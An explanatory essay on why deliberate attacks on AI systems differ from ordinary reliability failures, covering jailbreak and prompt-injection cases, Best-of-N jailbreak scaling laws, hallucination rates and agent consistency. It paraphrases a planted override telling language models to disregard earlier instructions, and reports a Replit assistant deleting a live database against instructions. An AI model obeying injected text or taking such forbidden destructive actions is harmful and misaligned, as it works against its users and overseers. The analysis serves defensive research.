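# Adaptive Adversaries and the Difference Between Security and Reliability Problems in AI

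## What separates a security problem from a reliability problem?

A *reliability problem* is a failure that arises from ordinary use or chance, at a rate that does not depend on anyone trying to cause it. A *security problem* is a failure that someone deliberately tries to cause, so its rate depends on that person's effort and skill. A chatbot that gets one date in two hundred wrong, whoever is asking, has a reliability problem. If a stranger can manipulate it into revealing a customer's address, it has a security problem, and how often that happens depends mostly on how many strangers try.

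The distinction between security and reliability is old in computing, and it matters for AI because of an argument about commercial incentives. AI companies lose customers when their products make ordinary mistakes, so they fix those mistakes without outside prompting. The same pressure may do much less to fix failures that an intelligent opponent searches for, because the opponent finds the rare worst case and uses it repeatedly until it is the usual case. Whether this is true matters to anyone outside the companies who is choosing which safety problems to work on.

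### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The argument mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, and a *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway.

In a mild case from January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp failed to get a customer-service phone number from the parcel firm DPD's chatbot and instead asked it for a poem about bad chatbots. Cyprus Mail's *UK parcel firm disables AI after poetic bot goes rogue* (2024) quotes the poem, which describes a chatbot named DPD as "useless at providing help". With more coaxing, the bot called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world and swore at him, according to BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched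 off the AI part of the chatbot. Many jailbreaks are one-offs like this, but an attacker can reuse a *universal jailbreak* across many harmful requests.

In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a CV, to turn the model against its user. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, suspected that software was writing the recruiters' messages he received, so he added a line to his LinkedIn profile telling any language model to disregard its earlier instructions and include a recipe for flan. The Daily Dot's *Can’t believe this actually works* (2025) reports that he soon received a recruiter's email containing a flan recipe. Mattis had no access to the recruiter's software beyond writing text that it would read.

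The trick works because a model does not distinguish internally between instructions it should follow and data it should only process, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The model uses everything in the prompt as text from which to predict the next fragment.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's

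*Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by Anderson and Needham, is the classic explanation of why an opponent changes the engineering, though it concerns programs much smaller than AI systems. It examines cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of two to five messages that computers use to prove who they are and agree on secret keys. Researchers kept finding errors in well-known protocols years after publication, even though programs that short should be easy to get right. Anderson and Needham attributed this to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. A network under such an opponent's control behaves like a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the most inconvenient moment. They called it Satan's computer, in contrast to Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident.

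In one of their cases, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The machine decrypted the PIN and compared it with what the customer typed, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card encoder put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. He then taught the trick to others. The scheme presumably worked well for honest customers, since wear on a card will hardly ever turn one valid account number into another. The bank therefore could not have found the flaw by counting ordinary failures.

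One of Needham's own protocols had a security flaw. In 1978 he and Michael Schroeder published a three-message protocol by which two parties, called Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. Seventeen years later, Lowe found that a third party, Charlie, could defeat it by waiting for Alice to contact him. Charlie forwards her opening message to Bob as though he were Alice. Bob replies with a secret number that only Alice can decrypt, and Charlie passes the reply on to her. Alice decrypts the number and returns it to Charlie, who uses it to convince Bob that he is Alice. The mathematician John Conway described the same trick in postal chess, where someone plays two grandmasters at once by relaying their moves to each other. The flaw was trivial to fix by including the parties' names in the messages. That gives some support to the view that security flaws are ordinary bugs, while the seventeen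 years it took to find the flaw give some support to the view that security is a different kind of problem. Anderson and Needham also reported that most real security failures in banking and electricity metering came from plain design and management blunders, which suggests that much insecurity is ordinary carelessness that someone exploited.

Bruce Schneier, another security specialist, adopted the phrase in his 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. He writes that a reliable program has to survive random errors, while a secure one has to survive an intelligent and malicious adversary who wants it to fail in the worst way at the worst time, "again and again". The repetition matters as much as the malice, because an adversary, unlike a random fault, repeats what worked.

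Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, apply the same test of intent to AI and illustrate it with message transmission. To catch errors from a noisy line, a sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. A checksum doesn't stop a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new one. Stopping a forger requires a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues call the accidental side "safety", but they concede that usage is inconsistent and that the *International AI Safety Report*, for example, also counts malicious use under safety. The older word "reliability" avoids this ambiguity.

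### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers have good numbers. They can state an *average-case failure rate*, meaning how often a system fails on inputs drawn from ordinary use, or a *mean time between failures*, the average running time from one failure to the next. In the early 1990s security had nothing comparable. The US Department of Defense graded systems by the safeguards their designers had put in, and a higher grade did not establish that a system would hold out longer under attack. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether the mathematics of reliability could fill the gap, and began by matching the concepts:

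| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Failure | Breach: behaviour that departs from the security requirements |
| Fault | Vulnerability |
| Usage environment | The attackers and what they do, together with normal use |
| Running time | Effort the attacker spends |
| Time to next failure | Effort to next breach |

A fault corresponds to a subset of all possible inputs, and the system fails whenever it receives an input from that subset. A vulnerability is a special kind of fault. Reliability and security problems differ in how the inputs arrive. A system with ordinary faults can fail whenever people use it, so hours of operation are a fair measure of the stress on it. They are not a useful measure for security, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, however weak it is. Ten years without a breach might therefore reflect strong defences or a lack of interest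 from attackers.

Time also misses much of what attackers do. They can study a system offline or practise on a different copy. They can plant a flaw before the system first runs. They can offer a bribe, where the size of the offer matters and its duration does not. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with effort, a quantity meant to cover money, hours, experience and ability. *Effort to breach* is what an attacker must spend, in time, money, computation or skill, before an attack succeeds. If E is the effort that the next breach will take, the security of a system is a curve:

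R(e) = P(E > e)

R(e) is the probability that a system is still unbreached after an attacker has spent effort e. In the simplest reliability models, the chance of failure in the next moment is constant. The corresponding curve for security is exponential, R(e) = exp(−λe), where λ is a constant rate of breaches per unit of effort. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that attacks would fit this model. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which makes each further unit of effort less likely to succeed. They also learn from failed attempts, which makes later effort more likely to succeed. The two effects might cancel out, but nobody had the data to tell. R(e) also might not fall to zero as e grows, because a system might have some chance of surviving unlimited effort. Much of the present disagreement about AI is over the shape of this curve.

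A company that wants to know how many breaches to expect next year also needs to know how much effort attackers will spend that year. This depends on what a breach is worth to them, which may differ from the owner's loss. The paper sets that question aside and treats security as the system's ability to withstand a given amount of effort.

Littlewood and colleagues saw a further difficulty in attackers' inventiveness. Reliability statistics assume an operational profile, a stable pattern of use from which inputs come. Attackers abandon methods that have stopped working and invent new ones, so the profile keeps changing. But they did not think this ruled out applying reliability methods to security. To a system's owner, an attacker's new idea and an unexpected natural event look much alike, since both are inputs the owner failed to foresee.

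Accidental breaches count as reliability problems. If a clerk sends a confidential file to the wrong address, the system has violated its security requirements without any attacker, and Littlewood and colleagues held that ordinary reliability methods, with time as the variable, can model such events. The distinction depends mainly on how the failure comes about, though they treated maliciously planted flaws as a security matter regardless of what triggers them. The DPD chatbot fits this scheme fairly well. According to the company, a botched update accidentally created the fault, and a bored customer then went looking for what the bot would say. If the same fault had instead made the bot insult one customer in a thousand unprompted, it would have been a reliability problem.

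The paper called all this tentative and proposed experiments in which "tame" attackers would try to break into a designated system. Attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses is now called *red teaming*, and AI developers and outside testers often do this. They usually report an *attack success rate*, which can mean either the share of attacks that succeed or the share of targets successfully attacked within a stated number of attempts. The same model can look strong on one measure and very weak on the other.

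### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the case for expecting companies to struggle with security problems has four steps.

1. Commercial pull fixes steady-rate failures. *Commercial pull* is the pressure on a developer to fix a failure because customers, revenue or liability depend on it. Failures that occur in ordinary use reach paying customers every day. They show up in complaints and logs, and they become rarer as engineers remove the faults behind them, a process that statisticians describe with reliability growth models.

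2. Search turns rare failures into likely ones. A flaw that ordinary users meet once in a million conversations hardly affects the product's reputation. Someone who wants that flaw does not draw conversations at random, and needs to find it only once.

3. Attackers adapt to fixes. A *static attack* is a fixed attack, usually from an existing collection, that does not change in response to the defence. An *adaptive adversary* observes a system or its defence and changes the attack in response. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, draw the line at feedback: software that rewrites a prompt without ever seeing the target's answer is still static, while a method that queries the target repeatedly and adjusts is "dynamic". A repaired bug does not look for another way in. An adaptive adversary does, so a patch may buy only a little time.

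4. The worst case therefore sets the harm that occurs. The *worst-case failure* is the failure found by the strongest search an opponent can afford. If opponents search, and go on searching after every repair, then the damage they do depends on that failure, and a falling average-case failure rate is little comfort.

If all four hold, a company can improve its product every quarter, by every measure its customers notice, and still leave it about as easy to abuse as before.

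### The case that jailbreaks are a temporary gap

The opposing view is that this problem is temporary. Chatbots are young products whose makers spent on capability first and defences later, and attackers have been exploiting the easy weaknesses. On this view, money and attention will close the gap, as they do with other defects.

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which measures the effort to breach a model in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Each weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which a defence already exists,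 and FAR.AI concluded that security "is a choice, not a limit of technology". The test left out dynamic attacks, so it supports that conclusion for static attacks but not for adaptive adversaries.

Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI, spent a decade doubting that anyone would make models robust to attack. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he says that defence now seems to have the advantage when an attacker wants detailed, extended help with something harmful. Imperceptible noise can flip an image classifier's output, but to give that kind of help, a language model has to understand the harmful request and keep cooperating for thousands of words, and a separate monitor may detect the problem at any point.

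On this view, searching for an attack takes considerable effort, and failed attempts leave traces that a defender can act on. Defenders also adapt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and the attacker then has to find a new one. A defender only needs to make a breach take more effort than the attackers who matter will put in, and the effort required has been rising. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. He credits engineering investment, though every system he describes still broke.

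Another precedent is SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a website's database through an ordinary form field. It was a common problem on the web for years, until better default tools made it rare. David C, who recounts this history, thinks the comparison with prompt injection is dangerous, because a language model cannot keep commands and data strictly apart the way a database can. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the software-security group OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Someone who believes the gap is temporary can accept all of this and look for the remedy outside the model. David C recommends using conventional software to limit what the system can do, so that an injected instruction can do little even if the model follows it.

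## How does commercial pressure reduce failures that occur at a steady rate?

The first premise, that companies reliably fix failures that occur in ordinary use, depends on a feedback loop. If a chatbot handles ten million conversations a day, a fault that spoils one conversation in a hundred affects 100,000 of them daily, while a fault that spoils one in a million affects ten. Nobody at the company needs to search for the common fault, because users run into it and some of them complain, post screenshots or cancel. Support staff keep seeing the same complaint, so engineers fix that fault first. They then move on to the next most common one.

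Public embarrassment probably leads companies to fix these failures faster. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe building a test of elementary questions at Google. They started from widely shared social-media posts showing leading models failing at tasks like counting, and wrote new questions of the same kinds. Developers can measure their models against such a test, so when a failure is mocked online, they may try to fix it in their next release.

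Commercial pressure often improves the next version of a product rather than the current one. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with" and promised to prioritise this. Later that month, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that feedback on Astra was mostly negative. He thought it solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted.

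Commercial pressure reduces a failure only if customers notice it, trace it to the product, and care about it more than about the money or time needed to fix it. A lawyer may never notice that a summary left out one clause of a contract. A shop that loses sales after an AI tool rewrites its product descriptions may blame the economy. A customer who dislikes errors may still prefer a fast, cheap model that makes some to a slow, expensive one that checks its work. Another difficulty is that some buyers cannot judge quality before they pay.

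### Ten times the reliability takes ten times the testing

*Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) describes how quickly the loop can make a large program reliable. Someone who tests a program at random finds the most obvious bugs first. After ten minutes they might find a bug that causes a failure about every ten minutes, and after half an hour, with luck, one that causes a failure every 42 minutes. After a million hours, most of the bugs that cause failures more often than once in a million hours are gone.

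To make this precise, suppose that bug i causes failures at an average rate of E_i per hour. The chance that it has not shown itself after t hours of testing is exp(−E_i t). If engineers remove every bug as soon as it causes a failure, and introduce no new ones, the expected failure rate that remains is

F(t) = Σ E_i exp(−E_i t)

Each term in the sum is the rate at which one bug causes failures, multiplied by the chance that the bug remains. (The formula in the main text of Anderson's paper omits the factor E_i, which would make the sum a count of remaining bugs. His appendix has the correct form.) Common bugs add little to the sum because they have almost certainly been removed, and a very rare bug adds little because it hardly ever causes a failure.

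The total depends on how many bugs there are of each rarity. Suppose their rates are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so that there are as many bugs that strike between once in ten and once in a hundred hours as between once in 100,000 and once in a million. The number of bugs with rates between x and x + dx is then (K/x)dx, where K is a constant that reflects how buggy the program was to begin with. The sum becomes an integral in which the two factors of x cancel:

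F(t) ≈ ∫ x · (K/x) · exp(−xt) dx = K ∫ exp(−xt) dx ≈ K/t

The failure rate is K/t as long as t is long enough for the most common bugs to have appeared but too short for the rarest ones. The mean time between failures is the inverse, t/K.

A program with K = 10 fails once every 100 hours after 1,000 hours of testing. Reducing that to one failure in 1,000 hours takes 10,000 hours of testing in total, and reducing it to one in 10,000 takes 100,000. Each tenfold improvement requires the same number of repairs, K ln 10, or about 23, but becomes more expensive because the next bug takes longer to appear.

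Part of the result holds for any distribution of bugs, not just an even spread. If N is the number of bugs left, testing removes them at the failure rate F, so N + Ft changes at the rate t·dF/dt. That is negative, because the failure rate only falls. So N + Ft never exceeds the number of bugs at the start, N₀, and F can never exceed N₀/t. Anderson also argues that large systems stay close to a K/t curve over a wide range of t. This would explain a pattern first noticed by an engineer named Adams in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, where reaching a mean time between failures of 100,000 hours took at least that many hours of testing.

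Under the formula, companies with many users have an advantage. Paid testers find fewer bugs over time, until finding the next one costs more than the damage it would do. It is then better for the company to release a trial version and let outsiders test it. Anderson expected this outside testing to account for most of the reliability growth fairly quickly, and a simple calculation supports this. A million people who each use a product for an hour a day do as much testing in one day as a hundred full-time testers do in about five years.

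Those hours of use reduce the failure rate only if failures lead to repairs. Adams reported that IBM fixed a bug the eighth time customers reported it. Under the assumptions above, waiting for the eighth report makes the failure rate eight times as high at any given moment, 8K/t instead of K/t. If only one failure in a thousand leads to a report and a repair, the rate is 1,000K/t. In both cases the rate is still inversely proportional to use, so even a slow or indifferent company eventually reaches a low failure rate if it has enough customers. However, no amount of use will reduce failures that customers never notice.

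AI fits the formula only loosely, because the formula assumes that repairs introduce no new bugs, whereas AI developers regularly replace one model with another that has different weaknesses. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on one coding-related test because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. Some of the accumulated testing no longer counts for a failure of that kind.

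The way people use a system also changes. Anderson notes that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, then quickly show a number of bugs when someone else tries it. As AI systems improve, people give them harder and more varied work, so customers may encounter about as many failures as before even when the system has become better at everything it used to do.

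### Agents that succeed once but not every time

Researchers have started to measure whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating software, can do the same job repeatedly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times. They also reworded the instructions and made some of the software tools fail. They left out deliberate attacks, so their results cover only reliability problems.

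Two years of rapid progress in capability had brought only small gains in agents' overall reliability score. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the general tasks. The three companies' leading models scored about the same, so none had pulled ahead by competing on reliability. Most agents handled tool errors well, but some failed when a request to cancel a subscription was reworded as a request to end a plan, a kind of variation common among ordinary customers.

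This is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks, because the score deliberately leaves out how often an agent succeeds. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds in four of five gets 0.36. A customer would much rather have the agent that scores 0.36 than the one that always fails. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were substantially more accurate, so the average-case failure rate on these tasks fell, but the customer's ability to predict which attempts would fail hardly improved.

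The details are consistent with developers improving what they work on. Newer models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. Rabanser and colleagues took this as a sign that developers had deliberately trained for these qualities. Consistency from one run to the next improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

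Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which the same paper cites, so weak demand for reliability does not seem to be the explanation. But programmers have widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes, because a person checks the code before it takes effect. That check makes each mistake less harmful to the customer and presumably weakens the pressure to prevent it. When an agent issues refunds without anyone checking, its mistakes directly cause financial losses.

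*One Success Isn't Reliability* (August 2026), a larger test, gives the premise more support. It covers 507 business tasks, with 20 runs of each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of single runs, and its estimated chance of succeeding twenty times in a row, averaged over the tasks, was 12%. For the later GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 58% and 47%. The single-run success rate rose by a quarter, while the chance of twenty straight successes roughly quadrupled. Rabanser and colleagues had tested nothing newer from OpenAI than GPT-5.5, so they may have stopped just before a real improvement, although two models on one benchmark are weak evidence of a trend. The figures also don't separate the effect of customer complaints from that of a general increase in ability.

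Astra's failures should also be easier to fix because they were concentrated in certain tasks. If every run had independently had a 58% chance of success, twenty successes in a row would have happened about once in 50,000 attempts. The actual rate was 47%, which means that Astra succeeded almost every time on many tasks and failed often on others. A customer can report a task that keeps failing, and an engineer can reproduce it. The failures of Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, were more intermittent. It solved 94% of the tasks at least once in twenty runs, but its chance of twenty successes in a row was only 18%. Intermittent failures are harder to diagnose, and a customer who succeeds on a second try may not report the first failure.

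Even elementary questions show some of this inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 prompts in groups of four closely related variants, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every repeat, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. These figures overstate how often people meet such errors in daily use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five leading models had gotten wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so developers know where to look.

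The feedback loop prioritizes failures by how many people encounter them, which is a poor guide when severity varies. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. One such event can matter more than thousands of clumsy replies. Publicity can make a rare failure a top priority, but only after someone has suffered it.

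### Why some leading models still guess

When a language model does not know a fact, it can say so or make something up, which is usually called hallucination. Hallucinations are among the best-known failures of chatbots, and they can occur without an attack. If demand for reliable products were enough to remove a failure, hallucinations should be disappearing everywhere.

Some companies have greatly reduced how often their models give wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives none when a model declines to answer. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, and the maximum is 100. When the test appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In October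 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. The comparison therefore probably understates the improvement.

The same test also reports a "hallucination rate". This is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it does not know, and the leading models differ enormously:

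| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |

These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly. If two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a 59% rate gets about 24 of the other 40 wrong, while the one with a 4% rate gets fewer than two wrong. On the remaining questions, they admit ignorance or answer partially. A user who checked every answer would notice the difference, but people mostly ask questions because they do not know the answer.

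The most likely reason guessing persists seems to be that a confident wrong answer looks just like a confident right one, whereas "I don't know" is an obvious disappointment. Users will therefore tend to complain too much about unanswered questions and too little about guesses, and a company that follows their complaints closely could end up with a model that guesses more. Many tests also encourage guessing because they penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank one, so a guess can only help. GPT-6.2 Astra had a high rate of guessing, yet in November 2026 it ranked second both on the share of questions answered correctly and on the wider index that Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests.

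A lack of technique is a less convincing explanation, because Google's results show that a leading model can be made to guess rarely. But a model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure also withholds guesses that would have been right, and some customers would miss them. OpenAI may have judged, perhaps correctly, that its customers prefer the extra answers.

Google seems to have bet instead on reducing hallucinations. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations, which helped it equal the older GPT-6 Astra on the overall index. If customers move to models that guess less, OpenAI will have a strong reason to follow. But Google initially released both Argon and Carbon only to selected users, so it is too early to tell whether many people will choose a model for this reason.

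### A failure that everyone notices

Driverless cars are close to the ideal case for the feedback loop because a crash is hard to miss, the car belongs to a known company, and the consequences are expensive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, compared human drivers with the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google. Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

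Waymo's own figures are larger and more favorable. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as saying in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles and notes that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists. Together these numbers imply about 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles, where human drivers would have had about one every 260,000. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that the company claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

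The exact percentages call for some care, partly because crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers, as Hughes points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) also highlights an exception to the IIHS result in Austin. Local exceptions are to be expected if reliability depends on operating conditions. And the rarer a type of crash is, the more miles Waymo has to drive before anyone can estimate its rate, for the same reason that ten times the reliability takes ten times the testing.

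Still, Waymo was far safer than human drivers in both an independent comparison and the company's own, and only a very large error in the data would reverse that result. It is less clear how much commercial pressure contributed, because regulators can also take a robotaxi company's cars off the road, and a comparison with human drivers does not show how quickly Waymo's own crash rate fell. The case does show that a company can make a complicated AI system fail rarely in public, at least in ordinary traffic, where hardly anyone is trying to make it crash.

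## Why does a low average failure rate not stop someone who searches for failures?

Someone who wants a failure does not stop at one input. They can send thousands and ignore every attempt that goes nowhere. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

which is one minus the chance that all n attempts fail. Take a model that complies with a harmful request once in a thousand attempts, so that p is 0.1%. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts produce at least one success about 63% of the time, and 3,000 attempts about 95% of the time.

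If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. If the developer makes the failure ten times rarer, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. This helps a lot against someone who types each attempt by hand, but much less against someone with a script. At one cent per attempt, reducing the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises the attacker's average cost from $10 to $100.

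Customers can benefit from retries too, but they usually need a system to work every time, whereas an attacker needs only one success. A model like Kimi-K3, which completed most tasks at least once in twenty runs but few of them every time, will frustrate a customer who depends on it.

The formula holds only if nobody interrupts the attacker. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of leading the company to close the attacker's account. With p at 0.1%, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is about 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 9%. The attacker still needs about 1,000 attempts, but now goes through about eleven accounts. Opening that many is hard if each one requires an identity document, but easy if an email address is enough. Closing accounts doesn't stop an attacker who has downloaded the model and can run it without an account.

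### Repeating an attack that cannot work

The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that 1% of harmful requests succeed one time in ten, and the other 99% never succeed. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.1%. But after a thousand tries of every request, practically all of the vulnerable 1% would have succeeded at least once and none of the others would have, so the share of requests that ever succeed would level off at 1% instead of reaching 63%. A developer who knows only the average cannot tell these two situations apart.

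Real models seem to fall in between. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, found some requests that succeeded on nearly every attempt and many that never succeeded in 100. Describing these results required assuming that a share of requests had no chance of success. But 100 failures do not prove that a request can never succeed. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and the overall success rate was still rising at the 100th attempt.

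An attacker who stops making progress with one attack can change it. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how much even random changes help. They sent each of 159 harmful requests from a standard test set up to 10,000 times, with random changes to spelling and capitalization, until the model gave a harmful answer. Software graded the answers, and people checked every one it flagged.

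When the researchers made each request once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them, or one in 159. With 100 altered attempts per request, the attack success rate (here the share of requests that succeeded within a given number of attempts) was 41%. With 10,000 attempts, it was 78%, and 89% on GPT-4o. Running up to 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded for half of the requests. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the way success grew with the number of attempts is still informative.

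After 500 attempts, altered requests had broken 3.5 to 22 times as many targets as repeating the same request, depending on the model. But when Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only 15% to 46% of the time across models. The attack apparently works by adding randomness rather than by finding particular misspellings to which a model is vulnerable.

### Why each extra attempt achieves less

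Hughes and colleagues found that success grew roughly according to a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · n^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate after n attempts per request, and a and b are constants that depend on the model. The two Claude figures above give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. On that curve, 100,000 attempts would break about 88% of the requests, and a million would break about 93%. Once most requests have been broken, −log(ASR) is close to the share still unbroken, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves that share. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000 text attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

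This seems to conflict with the retry formula, under which the chance of continued failure falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the discrepancy. Each request follows the formula, but requests vary widely in difficulty. The first attempts break the easy ones, which leaves harder requests on average, so later attempts succeed less often.

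The mathematics resembles the derivation of the K/t curve for software bugs. Let f(p) be the distribution of single-attempt success rates across requests, and suppose that near zero it behaves like C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant. The share of requests still unbroken after n attempts is then

∫ (1 − p)^n f(p) dp ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) exp(−pn) dp = C · Γ(b) · n^(−b)

where Γ(b) is a number that depends only on b. The exponent therefore reflects how many very hard requests there are. A small b means a large stock of them, and slow progress for the attacker. Llama 3 8B had no such stock: every request broke within the available attempts, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

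An attacker who needs one specific answer may have to search for a long time, while one who would accept any of a hundred harmful answers can look for whichever is easiest to get. The average success rate per attempt does not reflect this difference.

A low average failure rate can also mislead a developer who is estimating the risk from repeated attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks on two models, using the same 159 requests. They tried to predict success after 1,000 attempts from the results of the first 100. The obvious method, putting each request's measured success rate into the retry formula, was wrong by 12 percentage points on average because it assumes that a request that fails 100 times will never succeed. Feng and colleagues instead assumed that success rates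 follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, which allows for requests that have a small chance of success but have not yet succeeded. Their average error was 1.7 points. In one case, the obvious method predicted 77%, theirs predicted 89%, and the true figure was 93%.

The ranking of attacks can even change with the number of attempts. On a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than text from a model trained to write jailbreaks, but by the fifteenth attempt they did better. A developer who tests each attack only once could therefore focus on the one that is less dangerous when attackers can retry.

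The power law may be an approximation. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests against small open models and found no fixed exponent. The equivalent of b rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred, so the share of unbroken requests fell faster and faster. A power law fitted to the first hundred attempts would have made the models look safer than they were. Biroli attributes earlier reports that success suddenly accelerates after very many attempts to small test sets, in which the curve follows the retry formula for the hardest request once only that request is left.

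Biroli's results also suggest that two models with the same average resistance can differ greatly in how easily they break under repeated attempts. When requests vary widely in difficulty, a model is easier to break with a few attempts but harder to break on every request, even with many attempts, because a few requests are far more resistant than average. Under stricter grading, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded. Biroli tuned the attack so that typical attempts would succeed 1% to 5% of the time, and mostly applied random noise inside the model, which users of a commercial chatbot cannot do. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how success rises with repeated attempts than of how weak any product is.

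The retry formula also applies to the grader's mistakes, which weakens all these measurements. If grading software wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will report a 63% success rate after 100 attempts on a model that never complied. When people checked a sample of the flagged answers in Biroli's experiment, they judged only 14% of the answers one grader had flagged to be harmful, compared with 79% for another grader. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the grader only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% of the time with a better grader. An informal check by hand gave 42%. Bad grading had roughly doubled the apparent success rate, but the corrected rate was still far from zero. This problem affects Hughes and colleagues' results less because they checked the flagged answers themselves.

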